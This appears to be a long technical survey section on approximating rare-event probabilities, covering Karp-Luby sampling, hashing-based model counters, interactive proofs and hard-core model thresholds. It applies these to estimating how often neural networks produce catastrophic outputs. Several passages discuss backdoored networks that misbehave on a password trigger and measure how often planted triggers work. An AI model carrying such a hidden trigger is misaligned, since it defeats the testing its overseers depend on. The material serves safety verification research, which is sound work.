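DNF formulas are among the easy cases. Counting a DNF formula's satisfying assignments exactly is #P-complete, but in 1983 Richard Karp and Michael Luby found an efficient randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) for the count. *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020) defines an FPRAS as an algorithm that gets within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and 1/δ. The scheme was originally applied to estimating how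 reliable a network is when its links can fail. A network goes down if all the links in some critical group fail, so the condition for failure is an OR of ANDs.

A single term is easy to analyze. If it contains k literals, on k different variables, it is true with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and we can produce a random assignment that satisfies it by fixing those k variables and tossing coins for the rest. Let W be the sum of these probabilities over all m terms. W is at least p, but it may be too large, because it counts an assignment several times if several terms are true. The algorithm measures the overlap:

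1. Pick a term at random, with probability proportional to its own probability.
2. Pick a random assignment that satisfies this term.
3. Score 1 if no earlier term in the list is also true under the assignment, and 0 otherwise.

The estimate of p is W times the average score. Steps 1 and 2 can produce a satisfying assignment in one way for each term it satisfies, and each way has probability 2⁻ⁿ/W. Only the way that picks the first true term scores 1, so each satisfying assignment adds 2⁻ⁿ/W to the expected score. Summing over all p·2ⁿ satisfying assignments gives an expected score of q = p/W.

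For (x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃), each term has probability 1/4, so W = 1/2. The first term yields the assignments 110 and 111, the second yields 011 and 111, and all four draws are equally likely. Only the draw of 111 from the second term scores 0, so q = 3/4 and p = 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. This matches a direct count, since three of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

The method is efficient because q is at least 1/m. No assignment satisfies more than m terms, so on average at least one draw in m scores 1. Applying the Chernoff bound to q instead of p gives a sample size of 3m ln(2/δ)/ε², which does not depend on how rare the event is.

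Suppose a detector has 1,000 terms of 40 literals each. Each term has probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so p is at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 10% accuracy at 95% confidence, Karp-Luby needs about 1.1 million samples, while naive sampling, which runs the detector on random inputs, needs at least 1.2 × 10¹². If the terms had 80 literals, p would be below 10⁻²¹ and naive sampling would need more than 10²⁴ samples, but Karp-Luby would still need about 1.1 million.

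Later work reduced the computation per sample. Step 3 checks every earlier term, which takes about 500 checks per sample in this example, or half a billion in total. In 1989, Karp, Luby and Neal Madras published a version that tests one randomly chosen term at a time. It needs about 3.2 million such tests by its standard formula, 8(1 + ε)m ln(2/δ)/ε². Researchers still work on the problem because it has uses in probabilistic inference and network reliability. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, 2026) presents a Monte Carlo method that determines during the run when it has enough samples, and stops evaluating a formula once the answer is clear.

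So the probability of a rare event need not be hard to estimate. Naive sampling rarely produces the event, but every Karp-Luby sample is an instance of it, and the estimate only has to be corrected for double counting. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) observes that the method works for any union of a moderate number of sets, not just those from DNF formulas, provided that we know the size of each set, can sample from it and can test membership.

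Some neural networks fit this description. One example is a network with independent Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, whose output is the sum of the ReLUs. The output is positive exactly when at least one ReLU is active. If each ReLU is active only when its weighted sum is at least seven standard deviations above average, each is active with probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹², so the probability p of a positive output is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. We can sample inputs that activate a chosen ReLU by drawing its weighted sum from the tail of the bell curve and shifting a random input to match. Karp-Luby then estimates p with 10% accuracy from the same 1.1 million samples. A language model's rare outputs come with no such list of causes, and finding one may be as hard as finding the inputs that produce those outputs.

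Parulekar and Liu avoid the waiting problem in a different way, by adapting multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ might be the product of nine factors of 1/10. The first factor is the chance that a score passes the first threshold, and each later factor is the chance that it passes the next threshold given that it passed the previous one. With 10,000 independent samples per level, or 90,000 in total, each factor has a relative error of about 3% and the product about 9%. It is difficult to obtain samples that have already passed a high threshold. Parulekar and Liu generate them with a random walk through the model's internal activations rather than its inputs. This avoids a search for triggering text, but the walk follows a fitted approximation to the true distribution of activations, so the estimate's accuracy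 depends on how good the fit is.

### Removing the randomness

Sampling solves the additive problem for any circuit, but the answer changes slightly from run to run and is wrong with some small probability. Complexity theorists have long asked whether a deterministic algorithm could do as well. In the Circuit Acceptance Probability Problem, as *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (2016) calls it, the algorithm is given a circuit and must estimate the circuit's probability of accepting a random input, up to a small additive error.

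The acceptance problem is central to the theory because every other use of randomness in yes/no computation reduces to it. Once the input is fixed, a randomized algorithm becomes a circuit that reads random bits. The circuit accepts with probability at least 2/3 if the right answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no, so a deterministic estimate of this probability with additive error below 1/6 is enough to determine the answer. Therefore, if the acceptance problem has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm, P = BPP.

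The converse needs a slightly stronger assumption. Deciding whether a circuit accepts with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 is a promise problem, since some circuits fall in between and an algorithm may give either answer on those. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for this problem exists exactly when P and BPP agree on promise problems as well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, call the existence of such an algorithm the central question in derandomization and design a system of logic around approximate counting to study it. Most theorists expect that one exists.

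One approach is to replace the random inputs with a fixed list chosen to work for every circuit of a given size. The other is to compute an estimate from the circuit's structure, much as a mechanistic estimator would use a network's weights. Neither has succeeded in general. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) discusses a version in which a circuit accepts either no inputs or more than half of them, and the task is to say which. Testing twenty random inputs gives the answer with an error probability below one in a million, but no known deterministic method solves this problem in polynomial time for every circuit.

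*A Note on Approximate Counting for k-DNF* (Trevisan, 2004) gives a deterministic algorithm with additive error ε for DNF and CNF formulas with at most k literals per term or clause. Its running time is linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in 1/ε, but doubly exponential in k. That the algorithm handles CNF as well as DNF illustrates how much weaker an additive guarantee is than a multiplicative one.

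Derandomizing Karp-Luby is also partly an additive problem. Because q is at least 1/m, an additive error of ε/m in q is a relative error of at most ε in p. *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm* (2012) notes that a good enough fixed list of test inputs for DNF formulas would therefore give a deterministic multiplicative approximation. OpenAI proved L = BPL in October 2026, a result that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, places "short of P=BPP". The theorem shows that randomness adds no power to yes/no computations whose memory is logarithmic in the input size, but it leaves open whether randomness helps polynomial-time algorithms in general, including those that estimate acceptance probabilities.

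### Which error a safety claim needs

Claims about rare events need accuracy that is closer to multiplicative than additive. The limit on error should be tighter for underestimates, because underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it.

The scoring rule in Wu and Hilton's experiments has this property. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is r − ln r − 1. An estimate 1,000 times too low scores about 992, while an estimate 1,000 times too high scores about 6. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, and they propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable asymmetry. In their tests, Wu and Hilton's trick of pairing parts of internal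 states tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a conservative auditor may prefer this bias, but a user worried about false alarms would not.

A safety case often needs only an upper bound, such as "p is below 10⁻¹²", rather than an estimate. If n random runs produce no hits, then p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting the 10⁻¹² bound by testing therefore takes three trillion runs without a hit, or about eight years of traffic at a billion requests a day.

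A detector's structure can make it far easier to prove that p is below 10⁻¹². For a DNF detector, W is an upper bound on p that requires no sampling. With 1,000 terms of 50 literals, adding up 1,000 numbers gives W = 8.9 × 10⁻¹³, which proves the claim. Some CNF detectors have equally simple proofs. If 207 of the clauses have three literals each and share no variables, they are independent, so the probability that they all hold is (7/8)²⁰⁷, just under 10⁻¹². Any further clauses can only lower p. The bound may be far above the true value and still prove the claim.

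NP-hardness rules out a method that always succeeds and whose running time grows slowly with rarity. It does not rule out testing at a fixed threshold such as 10⁻¹², where the number of samples is a constant, however large. But moving the threshold to 10⁻²⁴ multiplies the number of samples by a trillion, whereas we would like the running time to grow polynomially with the number of zeros. An algorithm that achieved this for every CNF formula, even if it only had to tell p ≤ τ from p ≥ 2τ, would decide satisfiability, because when τ = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, p is either zero or at least 2τ.

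The same limit applies to proofs that somebody else supplies. For a CNF formula with n variables, p is below 2⁻ⁿ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If every true claim that p is below 2⁻ⁿ had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

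## Counting by random hashing with a satisfiability solver

Random sampling almost never produces a rare output, and Karp-Luby needs a list of the output's possible causes. A satisfiability solver can instead search for bad inputs. It either finds an assignment that satisfies a formula or reports that none exists. One call only determines whether p is zero, but Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that enough calls can estimate p. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) gives the modern statement that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle (in effect, a perfect solver) can approximate any count in #P to within a factor of 1 + ε, where 1/ε may be any polynomial in the input size.

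### Halving the solution set

Suppose a network reads 60 random bits, and 2²⁰ of the 2⁶⁰ possible inputs produce a bad output. Then the probability of a bad output is p = 2⁻⁴⁰, and random testing needs about a trillion runs on average to find one. A solver can search for a bad input directly, then search for another after we add a clause that excludes the first. Listing all of them this way would take about a million calls, and with 2⁵⁰ bad inputs it would be impractical. Stockmeyer, building on work by Michael Sipser, proposed shrinking the set of bad inputs by a known factor before counting it.

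In the usual modern version, random parity constraints do the shrinking. To make one, include each input bit with probability 1/2, then flip a coin to decide whether the number of 1s among the included bits must be even or odd. For example, the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) has the satisfying assignments 010, 011, 101 and 111. If x₂ and x₃ must contain an odd number of 1s, only 010 and 101 survive. One constraint halves the set on average, so we double the two survivors and get the right count, 4. (We could also be unlucky. The same constraint on x₁ and x₃ leaves only 011, for an estimate of 2.)

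The full algorithm is:

1. Ask the solver for different bad inputs until it has found 25 or reports that there are no more.
2. If it found 25, add a random parity constraint and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, multiply the number of bad inputs found by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of constraints.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with fresh constraints and take the median of the estimates.

In the example, sixteen constraints leave about 2²⁰/2¹⁶ = 16 bad inputs, and multiplying 16 by 2¹⁶ gives the true count of 2²⁰. If 13 remain instead, the estimate is 13 × 65,536 = 851,968, which is 19% too low. A run with sixteen constraints makes at most 25 solver calls at each of 17 stages, or 425 in total.

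The constraints cut the set of all inputs from 2⁶⁰ to about 2⁴⁴, so the solver still has to find 16 bad inputs among 18 trillion. Hashing (scattering items into cells at random) makes the list of bad inputs short enough to count, but it doesn't make them any easier to find.

### Why pairwise independence is enough

Fixing 16 of the input bits to random values would be a simpler way to shrink the list, but it fails when the bad inputs resemble one another. Suppose the network has a backdoor and misbehaves exactly when the first 40 bits match a password. There are 2²⁰ such inputs, one for each setting of the other 20 bits. If we fix the first 16 bits to random values, all the bad inputs remain with probability 1/65,536, and otherwise none do. The average number remaining is still 16, but almost every run would give a count of zero.

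Parity constraints work however the bad inputs are arranged. Any single input satisfies a random constraint with probability 1/2, because a coin flip sets the required parity. Two different inputs disagree on at least one bit, and including or leaving out that bit changes whether their parities match. So the parities match half the time, and both inputs satisfy the constraint with probability 1/4, which means that whether one input satisfies it is independent of whether the other does.

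Any three different inputs are independent in the same way, but four may not be, because if three inputs survive, so does their bitwise XOR. This doesn't affect the variance of the number of survivors, which depends only on pairs. Each of the 2²⁰ bad inputs survives sixteen constraints with probability 2⁻¹⁶, so the number of survivors has a mean of 16 and a variance just under 16. Its standard deviation is about 4, a quarter of the mean.

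By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of survivors differs from 16 by 8 or more with probability at most 16/8² = 1/4, so an estimate from sixteen constraints is within a factor of two with probability at least 3/4. The median of 19 such estimates is within a factor of two with probability above 99%, since at least ten of them would have to be off by more than that for the median to be. The algorithm is also unlikely to stop far too early. After ten constraints we expect 1,024 survivors with a standard deviation of 32, so by the same inequality the chance of fewer than 25 is at most about 0.1%.

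Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 6*, proves the theorem with a slightly different procedure, which compares the count with successive powers of two. To test whether the count is closer to 2ᵏ or 2ᵏ⁺¹, it hashes the solutions into 2ᵏ⁻⁵ cells and asks the oracle whether one cell contains more than 48 of them. Each comparison is right with probability at least 3/4, and repeating it makes the answer reliable. This gives an estimate within a factor of two. Joining independent copies of the network by AND improves the factor to 1 + ε.

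### Estimating and finding

Multiplicative estimation is therefore about as hard, in the worst case, as finding a bad input. Stockmeyer's algorithm turns a perfect solver into an estimator. Conversely, a multiplicative estimate shows whether p is positive, so it can replace the yes/no oracle in the bit-by-bit search for a solution. For a network with 60 input bits, this search takes about 60 estimates.

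Exact counting appears to be much harder. By Toda's theorem, an oracle for exact counts is enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time, while approximate counting lies within the hierarchy's third level. Trevisan concludes that the two can't be equivalent unless the hierarchy collapses, meaning that some fixed level contains every problem in it. If P = NP, exact counting might still be infeasible, but approximate counting would take polynomial time without randomness, because Stockmeyer also gave a deterministic version that uses an oracle for second-level problems.

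Estimating and finding are equivalent for algorithms that must work on every network, but the equivalence can fail for a particular network, such as one that computes SHA-256. A hashing counter would make no progress on that network, while the coin-flip estimate can be computed immediately. That estimate has no guarantee, though, and would be badly wrong if SHA-256 had a hidden flaw that favored the chosen output.

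### Counting and sampling

Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that approximate counting is also equivalent to sampling solutions almost uniformly. Their theorem applies to problems where fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, as it does for formulas, circuits and networks.

If we can count satisfying assignments, we can sample one uniformly by choosing one bit at a time. In the formula above, two of the four satisfying assignments have x₁ = 0, so we set x₁ to 0 with probability 2/4. If x₁ = 0, both remaining assignments have x₂ = 1 and one has x₃ = 1, so we set x₂ to 1 and toss a fair coin for x₃. This procedure produces each satisfying assignment with probability 1/4.

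Given a sampler, we can count the solutions by estimating what fraction of them a single solution makes up. About half of the samples have x₁ = 0. We fix x₁ = 0 and sample again, and every sample has x₂ = 1. With x₂ fixed as well, half of the samples have x₃ = 1. The assignment 011 therefore makes up 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the solutions, so there are four. With n variables, the errors accumulate over n steps, so keeping the total relative error near ε requires a relative error of about ε/n in each fraction, which takes roughly n²/ε² samples per step. We also fix each variable at its more common value, so that no step depends on a tiny fraction.

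Importance sampling is hard to perfect because an algorithm that could sample from its ideal input distribution for any network, including networks with some inputs fixed, could also estimate p. For uniformly random input bits, this distribution gives every bad input the same probability and every other input probability zero. A perfect satisfiability solver is enough both to sample from it and to estimate p, since Stockmeyer's algorithm can use the solver to estimate the counts that the sampler needs.

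For some problems, it is easier to start with sampling. Computing the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s exactly is #P-complete, and Stockmeyer asked whether approximating it is NP-hard. Fortnow reports that Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda later found an efficient randomized approximation that uses a rapidly mixing random walk and needs no NP oracle.

### Hashing counters in practice

No perfect solver exists, but modern solvers handle many large formulas. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* introduced ApproxMC, which, like its successors, combines such a solver with random parity constraints. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and ApproxMC adds constraints until the number of survivors falls below a threshold. The formula in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) sets the threshold at about 72 survivors for ε = 0.8, which allows the estimate to be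 off by a factor of 1.8, and at about 1,300 for ε = 0.1.

Long parity constraints are the main practical difficulty. With 1,000 input bits, a random constraint involves about 500 of them, and even a constraint on 30 bits needs 2²⁹ clauses unless we add extra variables. CryptoMiniSat, the solver that ApproxMC uses, handles parity constraints directly with Gaussian elimination instead of expanding them into clauses. Using fewer bits per constraint also helps. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that sparser constraints usually come with a weaker bound on the variance, but *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020) found a way to sparsify them that speeds up counting and still gives a strong guarantee.

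Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) first applied these counters to neural networks, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*. They studied binarized networks, whose weights are 1 or −1 and whose neurons each output a single bit. Such a neuron outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs, or their negations, are 1, so it translates into clauses without any rounding. The translation adds many auxiliary variables, so the counter must count only settings of the input bits to avoid inflating the result.

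The experiments used 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, in one to three internal layers of 50 to 200 neurons. They used 1,056 formulas to measure how many slightly altered images a network misclassifies, how often a planted trigger works and how often a sensitive attribute changes a prediction. The counter finished 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each. Unlike that of random sampling, its running time did not depend on the number of solutions.

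Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) later made counting much faster in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* by building a version of ApproxMC whose solver works with binarized neurons directly. They tested it on 960 robustness queries from the benchmark by Baluta and colleagues, so the networks were no larger than before. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per query, their counter finished 868 queries, compared with 770 for ApproxMC on the translated formulas and 424 for Ganak, an exact counter. Even on networks this small, counting took noticeably longer than deciding whether any misclassified input existed, which the same solver did for all 960 queries in at most 75 seconds each.

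Other recent methods, which don't use hashing, give probability guarantees for larger networks with real-valued inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) bounds the network's output between two linear functions and splits the problem into cases according to whether particular ReLUs are active. The largest fully connected networks tested had ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 12.6 million weights for small color images. On those images, the method reached a verdict in every test, after about 7 seconds on average. On handwritten digits, it reached a verdict within two minutes in only 57% of tests.

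These verdicts are about common events, though. Each test checked whether a network keeps its correct answer with probability at least 95% when an image receives a little random noise, so a network that fails once in a thousand times could easily pass. The method also estimates some of the probabilities it needs by sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute an interval that must contain the probability of safe behavior. They cut the input space into boxes, prove that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and add up the probabilities. On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, the intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. The narrowest ran from 98.5% to 100%, so the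 failure probability could be zero or one in a hundred. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide.

So no current method can measure, with a guarantee, how often rare outputs occur in anything like a language model. Even yes/no verification is still difficult beyond a few million neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

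### Proving that bad inputs are common, or rare

A single bad input proves that p is positive, but there may be no short proof that p is zero. Similarly, proving that bad inputs are common is much easier than proving that they are rare.

In 1986, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser devised a short protocol for the easy direction, proving a lower bound on the count. Suppose a prover claims that a network has at least 2²⁰ bad inputs. A verifier, who can run the network but can't search for bad inputs, sends 18 random parity constraints, and the prover must reply with a bad input that satisfies all of them. If there are 2²⁰ bad inputs, four satisfy the constraints on average, and the chance that none do is at most 4/4² = 1/4. If there are at most 2¹⁶, the average is at most 1/4, so the prover succeeds with probability at most 1/4. Repeating the exchange makes the verdict as reliable as we like.

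The protocol can also distinguish 2K bad inputs from K, because taking four independent copies of the set raises the ratio between the two sizes from 2 to 16. *Primes via Zeros* (2025) states the theorem for a factor of 2, and for any set whose members have short proofs of membership.

A solver can serve as the prover. Suppose a formula stays satisfiable in all ten trials, each of which adds s random parity constraints. If the formula had fewer than 2ˢ⁻² solutions, each trial would succeed with probability at most 1/4, and all ten would succeed with probability less than one in a million. *On Lower Bounding Minimal Model Count* (2024) uses a similar bound for a related counting problem.

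The protocol can't show that a set is small. The prover would have to show that no bad input satisfies the constraints, but a dishonest prover could withhold any that do.

There is good reason to think that no other short protocol can do this for every network. AM (for Arthur-Merlin) is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs like Goldwasser and Sipser's, in which the verifier sends random bits, the prover replies, and the verifier rarely reaches the wrong conclusion. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) describes AM as a randomized version of NP. If the claim "this network has no bad inputs" always had such a proof, coNP would lie inside AM. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

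To see why, take a question of the form "is there an x such that for every y...?" The prover could name x and then prove the "for every y" part interactively. László Babai had shown that any fixed number of messages can be compressed into one random challenge and one reply. The question would then become "for every challenge, is there a convincing reply?" Swapping the two layers this way would let us merge adjacent layers in longer questions until only two remain.

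This obstacle applies to proofs with a fixed number of messages. Carsten Lund and colleagues showed that a prover can convince a verifier of the exact number of satisfying assignments if the number of messages can grow with the number of variables. But the prover in their protocol has to compute exact counts, which is harder than the original estimation problem.

An upper bound also becomes easier to check if the verifier secretly holds a randomly chosen bad input. The verifier sends the prover constraints that this input satisfies and asks which input it is. The prover can probably answer correctly if there are few bad inputs, because only the secret one is likely to satisfy the constraints, but has to guess if there are many. However, safety testers rarely have random samples of catastrophic inputs, and if they could draw them at will, they could probably estimate p without a prover.

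This asymmetry is bad for safety. A red team that can find bad inputs can convince anyone that p is at least 2⁻⁴⁰, but a developer who knows that p is far smaller may have no short proof of it. The worst-case result still allows short proofs for particular networks, and the computational no-coincidence conjecture relaxes what such a proof must establish. Yang and colleagues' counter produces certificates that list the surviving bad inputs. Without verifying the random choices, a checker tests each list against a proof that there are no other surviving bad inputs. Those proofs could have been exponentially long, but the checker confirmed 827 of the 832 counts for which the counter produced a certificate.

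## Counting independent sets: where approximation turns from easy to hard

Multiplicative estimation is NP-hard for CNF formulas, where finding even one satisfying assignment can be infeasible. But some counts are hard to approximate even when a solution is obvious. The best-understood example is the number of independent sets in a graph, because theorists know exactly how many neighbors each vertex can have before approximation becomes hard.

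### The hard-core model

An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, such as a group of people none of whom are friends. The hard-core model, which comes from physics, describes a gas whose particles can't sit on neighboring sites. It gives each independent set of size k the weight Lᵏ, where L is a positive number. The partition function, Z, is the sum of these weights, and each set's probability is its weight divided by Z.

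For example, a ring of four vertices has seven independent sets: the empty set, four single vertices and two opposite pairs. So Z = 1 + 4L + 2L². At L = 1, all the sets are equally likely and Z equals the number of sets, 7. Larger values of L shift probability toward larger sets.

Many rare-event probabilities are ratios of two such sums. Suppose a network reads one random bit per vertex, each equal to 1 with probability L/(1 + L), and outputs 1 if no edge joins two 1s. This is a CNF formula with a clause (not x or not y) for each edge, so a small ReLU network can compute it. With n vertices, a given independent set of size k comes up with probability Lᵏ/(1 + L)ⁿ, so

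p = Z/(1 + L)ⁿ.

The denominator is the partition function of the same vertices without any edges. At L = 1, the ring has p = 7/16, and 250 separate rings have p = (7/16)²⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰. Probabilities within the model are also ratios of total weights. In *Counting independent sets up to the tree threshold*, Weitz (2006) writes the probability that a random independent set contains a given vertex as the total weight of the sets containing it, divided by Z. For the ring at L = 1, this probability is 2/7.

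### The threshold

Computing Z exactly is #P-hard at L = 1 even if no vertex has more than three neighbors. The difficulty of approximating it depends on L and on the maximum degree D, the largest number of neighbors that any vertex has. For D ≥ 3, the critical value of L is

L_c = (D − 1)^(D−1) / (D − 2)^D.

L_c is 4 for D = 3, about 1.69 for D = 4, and close to e/D when D is large. If L is below L_c, Weitz's algorithm approximates Z to within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, without using randomness. If L is above L_c, no efficient randomized approximation scheme exists unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes/no problems that can be solved by a fast randomized algorithm that may sometimes miss a "yes" but never reports a false one. Theorists doubt that it contains all of NP. *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Sly, 2010) proved the hardness result for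 L slightly above L_c. *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs* (Sly and Sun, 2012) and *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models* (Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda, 2012) extended it to every L above L_c.

Plain counting is the case L = 1, which is below the threshold at D = 5 (about 1.053) and above it at D = 6 (about 0.763). Approximate counting is therefore easy up to degree 5 and hard from degree 6. Before Weitz and Sly, nobody knew whether it was easy or hard for any degree from 5 to 24.

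The empty set is always independent, so Z is never zero, and the hardness can't come from telling zero from nonzero. Even a rough estimate can be hard. Liu and Yin (2026), in *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^(1/3))) Time*, point out that for any fixed L above L_c, estimating Z within a factor of e^(cn) is NP-hard on graphs where every vertex has D neighbors, for some constant c > 0 that depends on D and L.

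### Why influence fades below the threshold

The formula for L_c comes from a calculation on trees. Suppose every vertex of a tall tree has D − 1 children. Let R be the odds that a vertex is in the random set (the probability that it is in, divided by the probability that it is out), ignoring everything above it. A vertex can be in the set only if all its children are out, and each child is out with probability 1/(1 + R′), where R′ is the child's odds. So

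R = L/(1 + R′)^(D−1).

We can apply this rule level by level, starting at the bottom of the tree. With L = 1 and D = 5, the odds approach 0.325 whatever we do to the bottom level, so the root is in the set about 24.5% of the time. With D = 6, if we force every vertex on the bottom level into the set, the odds keep alternating between two values, however tall the tree is. The root is in the set about 42% of the time when the bottom is an even number of levels down and about 6% of the time when it is an odd number.

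The odds settle if a small change in R′ causes a smaller change in R. Near the point where R = R′, the change in R is (D − 1)R/(1 + R) times as large as the change in R′. This factor equals 1 when R = 1/(D − 2), and substituting that value into L = R(1 + R)^(D−1) gives L_c.

Weitz proved that influence fades at least as fast on any graph of maximum degree D as it does on the tree. For a vertex v, he arranges all the walks from v that never revisit a vertex into a tree. Where a walk would close a loop, he places a leaf and fixes it as in or out of the random set by a simple rule. The root of this tree is in the random set with exactly the same probability as v. The tree can be exponentially large, but below the threshold its distant branches barely affect the root's probability, so the algorithm cuts the tree off at a depth proportional to log n.

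These probabilities are enough to compute Z by fixing one vertex at a time, as in the reduction from counting to sampling. For the ring at L = 1, the chance that every vertex is out is 5/7 × 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/7, which is 1/Z. Weitz's algorithm thus estimates a possibly tiny probability from the graph's structure, without sampling. ARC would like a mechanistic estimator to do the same for neural networks.

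Sampling also works below the threshold if it is done by a random walk. One such walk, Glauber dynamics, repeatedly picks a random vertex and redraws its state given its neighbors. At L = 1, the vertex is left out of the set if any neighbor is in it, and otherwise is included with probability 1/2. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) cites proofs that about n log n steps are enough if L is any fixed percentage below L_c.

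### Two competing phases

Above the threshold, the even and odd levels of the tree can behave differently at any distance. The same split appears in finite graphs, including the random bipartite graphs Sly used, which have two equal sides and edges only between them. A typical independent set in these graphs contains far more vertices from one side than the other, and balanced sets have an exponentially small share of the total weight. The two types of typical set, left-heavy and right-heavy, are the model's phases. Glauber dynamics must pass through balanced sets to move between phases, which takes exponential time.

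That only shows that one algorithm is slow. To show that the problem is hard, Sly used each random graph as a switch with two positions. The reduction starts from MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It replaces each vertex with a switch, and for each edge it links some left-side vertices of one switch to left-side vertices of the other, and likewise on the right. If both switches are left-heavy or both are right-heavy, these links rule out many independent sets, so opposite positions carry more weight. With enough links, almost all the weight falls on independent sets whose switch positions form a maximum cut. An efficient approximation scheme for Z would therefore solve MAX-CUT.

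These counting results never relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in October 2026. The conjecture is about optimization, and it implies that for many problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard.

A particular graph can be easy even above the threshold. Ju and colleagues cite algorithms that work for every L on random bipartite graphs of large enough fixed degree, so switches of this type can be easy to analyze one at a time. On random graphs that need not be bipartite, Glauber dynamics remains fast up to L of order 1/√D, well past the threshold of about e/D when D is large.

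*#BIS-Hardness for 2-Spin Systems on Bipartite Bounded Degree Graphs* (2013) shows that, above the threshold, approximating the partition functions of bipartite graphs is as hard as approximately counting independent sets in arbitrary bipartite graphs, a problem called #BIS. Nobody has found a polynomial-time approximation for #BIS or proved that approximating it is NP-hard. Liu and Yin's algorithm approximates #BIS in time exp(O(n^(1/3) log^(4/3) n)), far less than the best known algorithms for satisfiability take.

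Hardness also sets in gradually above L_c. Let L = (1 + δ)L_c, so that δ is the relative distance above the threshold. For fixed D and small δ, Ju and colleagues show that the worst-case running time of Glauber dynamics is a polynomial times the exponential of a constant multiple of nδ²/D. Doubling δ therefore quadruples the exponent. The time remains polynomial as long as δ is at most about √(D log n / n), which shrinks as the graph grows. For δ that shrinks at suitable rates, they also prove that any algorithm that beat this exponent by a fixed power would give a similar speedup for satisfiability, far larger than that of October's new algorithms. The proof doesn't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the result still holds now that the hypothesis has been refuted.

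### Boltzmann machines

Some neural networks are models of this kind. A Boltzmann machine represents a probability distribution over units that each take the value 1 or −1. The probability of a configuration is proportional to e raised to a sum. The sum has a term w·s·t for each connection, where s and t are the values of the two units and w is the connection's weight, and it can also have a term for each unit that biases it toward one value. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a visible layer, which holds the output, and a hidden layer, with connections only between the layers. RBMs were building blocks of early deep learning.

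The probability of an output x is again a ratio. The numerator sums the weights of all configurations whose visible units equal x, and the denominator is the partition function. The numerator is easy to compute because the hidden units are independent once x is fixed, so the sum becomes a product with one factor per hidden unit. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, proved that the denominator is hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the probability of a given output of n visible units to within a factor of e^(Kn), for any constant K. With K = 1 and n = 100, that factor is about 10⁴³. This holds even if the algorithm may choose which output to evaluate. Long and Servedio also showed that no efficient algorithm can build an approximate sampler for every RBM unless NP = RP.

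Their proof makes one configuration dominate. With n visible and n hidden units, if M is the largest exponent of any configuration, then Z lies between e^M and 4ⁿe^M, so ln Z is within 1.39n of M. Approximating M is NP-hard when the weights have mixed signs, and if M is much larger than n, an estimate of ln Z is also a close enough estimate of M. The argument therefore works only if the weights can grow faster than n, and it doesn't apply to machines with modest weights.

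If all the weights are positive, M is easy to find, because setting every unit to 1 maximizes every connection's term. This case is the ferromagnetic Ising model. It too can have two phases, mostly 1 and mostly −1, and Glauber dynamics can take exponential time to cross between them. But in 1993 Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found an efficient way to approximate the partition function at any connection strength, provided that all the biases favor the same value. So two phases aren't enough to make a model hard, and Sly's reduction also needs links that favor opposite phases, which can encode a difficult optimization problem.

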